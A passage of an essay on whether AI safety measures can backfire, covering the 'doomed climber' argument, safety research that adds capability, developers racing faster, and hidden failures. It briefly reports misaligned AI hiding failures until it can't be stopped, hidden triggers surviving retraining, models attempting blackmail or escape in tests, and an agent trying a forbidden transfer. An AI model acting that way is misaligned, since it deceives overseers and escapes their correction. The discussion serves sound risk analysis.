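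If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can use the rate of reversals in crime prevention or medicine to estimate the rate in AI. Past cases still give some reason not to assume that a safeguard will backfire just because it could. They are less useful for judging how severe a reversal would be, because a bad mentoring scheme or activity tracker can't cause a catastrophe.

### The doomed climber

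Another kind of argument doesn't depend on how often past reversals occurred, because it tries to show that safeguards make things worse by working as intended. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make such an argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If she falls now she will break a few bones, and if she falls later she may die, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. The argument about AI has four premises:

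1. A safety failure will occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we provide safeguards than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

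It follows that we shouldn't provide the safeguards. The premises are about what to expect on average, so an occasional lucky outcome doesn't refute them. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend the argument to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to reject.

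The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose the damage an AI could do doubles every year. Without a safeguard, it fails after three years and does 8 units of damage. With one, it fails after five years and does 32, so the safeguard quadruples the harm. But if the safeguard also gives the AI a chance of never failing, the expected damage is 32 multiplied by the probability of failure. The safeguard is then worth having if that probability is below 25%.

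Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safeguards to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. First, safeguards can only be so reliable because they depend on fallible programmers, regulators and off switches. Second, safety requires a precision that causing damage does not. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and each further improvement is harder still. Third, even if AI helped to build protection as fast as it became dangerous, the balance between the two would fluctuate, and a brief lapse in a very powerful system could be disastrous.

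These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can make AI perfectly safe, but they don't make failure certain within any particular period. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) measures reliability in "nines", where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If a system has the same chance of failing every year, going from two nines to three extends the average wait for a failure from 100 years to 1,000. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that the system will be far more powerful by then. But its power may level off, or people may decide to stop increasing it, and in either case the extra reliability is purely a benefit.

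Another reply is to accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage, as a net beneath the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that death is irreversible. They concede, though, that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab one as she fell. Some AI safeguards look more like handles than chalk. A developer may use a more powerful model because a monitor is in place, but the monitor may also help the developer shut that model down sooner.

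The last group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but is plainly right. Cappelen and colleagues agree that saving the village is right, but doubt that AI is similar. A small AI disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one, and AI that seems safe might attract more funding and reach the catastrophe sooner. They accept that the net effect is complicated.

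The argument for refusing a safeguard depends heavily on what people do after a failure. A climber who falls is back on the ground, but a developer whose model causes a disaster still has its chips and research, and can continue from where it was unless somebody intervenes. If nobody does, refusing the safeguard adds an early disaster without preventing the later one.

The argument also has a limit, which Cappelen and colleagues mention in a footnote. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher makes the fall no worse. If an AI could already kill everyone, delaying its failure would give people more time without making the outcome much worse, unless some fates are worse than extinction.

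One commenter on the forum LessWrong, who had only skimmed the paper, objected that the main safety measure people are arguing for is a pause in development. A pause would keep AI from becoming more powerful, so the third premise is false for it. Cappelen and colleagues may agree, since they list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument might support. Their argument is against safeguards that let AI become more powerful, not against limits on its power.

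### Safety research that makes models more capable

Safeguards can make AI more powerful when safety research improves models generally. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such improvements "capabilities externalities". For example, researchers might train a model on people's preferences to teach it human values, but people prefer clever answers, so the training also makes the model cleverer. Similarly, researchers can make a model more truthful by making it more honest or just by making it more accurate, and greater accuracy is useful for almost any purpose, including harmful ones.

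Hendrycks and Mazeika think safety research can hasten the dangers of AI in this way, but that researchers can avoid doing so. They recommend measuring a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model recognises inputs unlike anything in its training. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate.

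A more capable model may also avoid more mistakes, so a gain in capability isn't a revenge effect by itself. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable, and would probably have found many of the same improvements without safety research. Safety research is responsible only for the progress that would otherwise have come later or not at all, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much that is.

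### Spending safety on speed

Developers might also respond to better safeguards by moving faster, as drivers may with better brakes. Drivers compensate most for protection they notice and can take advantage of, and AI developers are in a good position to notice better safeguards and take advantage of them.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three. Each company therefore gets the full reward for its own speed but considers only a third of the danger it adds.

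At the start, the companies put half their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate from data. Gan then makes safety research more productive and lets the companies adjust their speed.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if speed stays the same | Risk after companies adjust | Offset share |
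|---|---|---|---|
| 25% higher | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Doubled | 32% | 44% | 29% |

The companies offset roughly a quarter to a third of the added safety, which is well short of a reversal. These shares depend on assumptions, such as how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. Gan set that value so that the companies would choose the starting speed. Real developers might offset a larger or smaller share.

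Limiting speed directly worked much better in the model. A common rule on how much computing power companies could use for capability research, chosen to maximise their joint value, cut the risk from 75% to 6% and lengthened the race from 18 months to 69. Gan contrasts this with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and does not address speed. Gan concludes that it could reduce risk but won't slow the race.

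### Failures that stay hidden

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025) argues that when an AI misbehaves, developers usually retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. The article is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting development of the most advanced AI. Researchers have found hidden triggers in models that appeared to be repaired, which shows that the concern about retraining is realistic.

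Fixing the failures that testing reveals can have an effect similar to suppression bias. Suppose a model fails 100 times a year. Ninety of the failures are of kinds that show up in testing, and each does one unit of harm. The other ten occur only in rare situations and do ten units each, so the total harm is 190 units. If developers eliminate 80 of the visible failures, the total falls to 110. Hidden failures now make up half of those that remain, up from a tenth, but there are still ten of them.

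The repair backfires only if something else changes. If people trust the repaired model and use it 73% more, total harm returns to 190. Giving it riskier tasks could have the same effect with no increase in use. In both cases exposure to harm grows, as it does when more people build behind a levee, though the extra use may bring benefits that justify the risk.

A misaligned AI might also deliberately hide its failures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes how such a system could behave well so that people deploy it or make it more capable, then cause catastrophic harm once they can't stop it. Training that removes visible misbehaviour could make such a system look trustworthy.

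Using several safeguards helps less if they share a weakness. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.1% if their failures were independent. But if a shared weakness lets 2% of dangerous actions past all three, the combined miss rate is about 2%, or 20 times as high. That is still better than relying on one safeguard, provided the developer doesn't plan as though the rate were 0.1%.

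### Testing, withdrawal and accumulated knowledge

The usual answer to these worries is that developers can test safeguards and withdraw the harmful ones. In the earlier example, a 17% chance of a severe reversal made the safeguard too dangerous to use. Suppose further tests would catch four out of five harmful safeguards before anyone relied on them, without rejecting any good ones. The chance of adopting a harmful one would fall to about 3.5%, and expected harm would fall by 29% instead of rising by 55%.

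Withdrawing a faulty instruction is easy, but holding back a model because its safeguards are inadequate is much harder, since the developer may lose months of revenue and its lead over rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that learning a system is unsafe is of little use if the developer can't stop. A race makes stopping harder and leaves less time to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

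Safety research also differs from the climber's chalk because its results can accumulate. Gan assumes that safety knowledge keeps protecting later models. In the scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort cuts the danger from every later model to about 36% of what it would have been.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), also by Gan, shows how a delay could help. In the model, a company's computing power quadruples every year. A company that starts a year late can therefore follow the same research schedule using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can spend much of the rest on safety. One policy of this kind left an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed.

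These results depend on lessons from weaker models still applying to stronger ones. If the most capable systems fail in new ways, a company could spend the year learning to prevent the wrong failures. Gan also acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

Having no safeguards could easily be worse. The climber argument assumes that without safeguards, AI would fail while it was still fairly weak, but developers might make it powerful anyway. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion, who thought the argument was excellent, added that people seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising way to align AI. In Gan's model, companies also didn't slow down when safety research was a quarter less productive. They put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allowed, and the chance of catastrophe rose to 89%.

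### Restrictions that could backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor use the argument from revenge effects against drastic restrictions on AI. They see AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, which people can keep under control without extreme measures. They particularly criticise nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download.

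Such limits would leave more of the economy relying on a few models, so a single flaw could affect a huge number of applications. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. The limits would also leave only a few companies' researchers with the access they need for safety work. Governments that relied on keeping AI scarce might neglect other defences, and would then be unprepared if someone stole or leaked a model.

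Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with limited exceptions, safety measures based on nonproliferation make the risks worse in the long run. They claim a reversal but don't estimate its size. Their conclusion also depends on their view of AI. If a single advanced system could cause a catastrophe that no other defence would contain, each additional developer would add to the risk, and limiting their number might be worth the loss of resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some policies they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

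Almost any policy could backfire, including a ban, a voluntary audit or a decision to do nothing, so that possibility alone is no reason to prefer one over another. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest looking for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them were wrong. Their examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and requirements to report incidents. These are less burdensome than a ban, though they may not be enough if AI is as dangerous as the climber argument assumes.

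### Warning shots

Hirschman was optimistic about reform partly because he thought governments could correct a policy that was backfiring. People disagree about whether AI will allow such corrections. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses a dispute between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so engineers can improve its guardrails step by step, as they did with the turbojet. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine, because it would need bug-free software, maintained forever. He adds that people can recover from a cybersecurity mistake but get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

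Optimists and pessimists about AI safeguards could both be right about different failures. Developers get many chances to improve a chatbot that flatters its users, but they may get none to fix a system that escapes human control. Preventing that larger failure may depend on whether smaller ones happen first and people learn from them. Writers on AI risk call these smaller failures warning shots.

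*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives several reasons not to count on warnings to bring about better safeguards. A superintelligent AI wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could easily stop, so a visible disaster would probably involve a weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. People may also get used to warnings. Models have already tried to blackmail people or escape in laboratory tests, but only some of the time and in contrived situations, so a slightly more competent attempt may not seem like news.

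Even a clear warning is of limited use if nobody can work out what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and fix them. AI developers don't understand their models nearly as well. The article also cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which some experts thought might have started with a laboratory leak. Governments still did not agree on a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

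*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes several ways humanity might survive advanced AI and notes that they call for different strategies. People who hope for a ban on more powerful systems should be ready to use an accident to win support for one, while those who hope to detect and disable dangerous systems should try hard to prevent accidents. If only a ban would work, a safeguard that prevents every small accident could have a revenge effect by removing an opportunity to win support for one.

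In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stress that they don't support causing accidents. They also doubt a related proposal to use public anger about automation to win a ban. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England. A European ban might have no effect on American or Chinese policy, and countries without one could expect faster economic growth. A ban also becomes harder as an economy relies more on AI.

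However, safeguards can preserve warnings. Software that blocks an AI agent's forbidden bank transfer can also record the attempt, so the bank learns about the problem without losing the money. But retraining the model until it stops trying may remove the evidence along with the behaviour. AI developers could learn from near misses, as airlines do, if they kept records of what their safeguards caught, investigated the causes and shared the results with their competitors.
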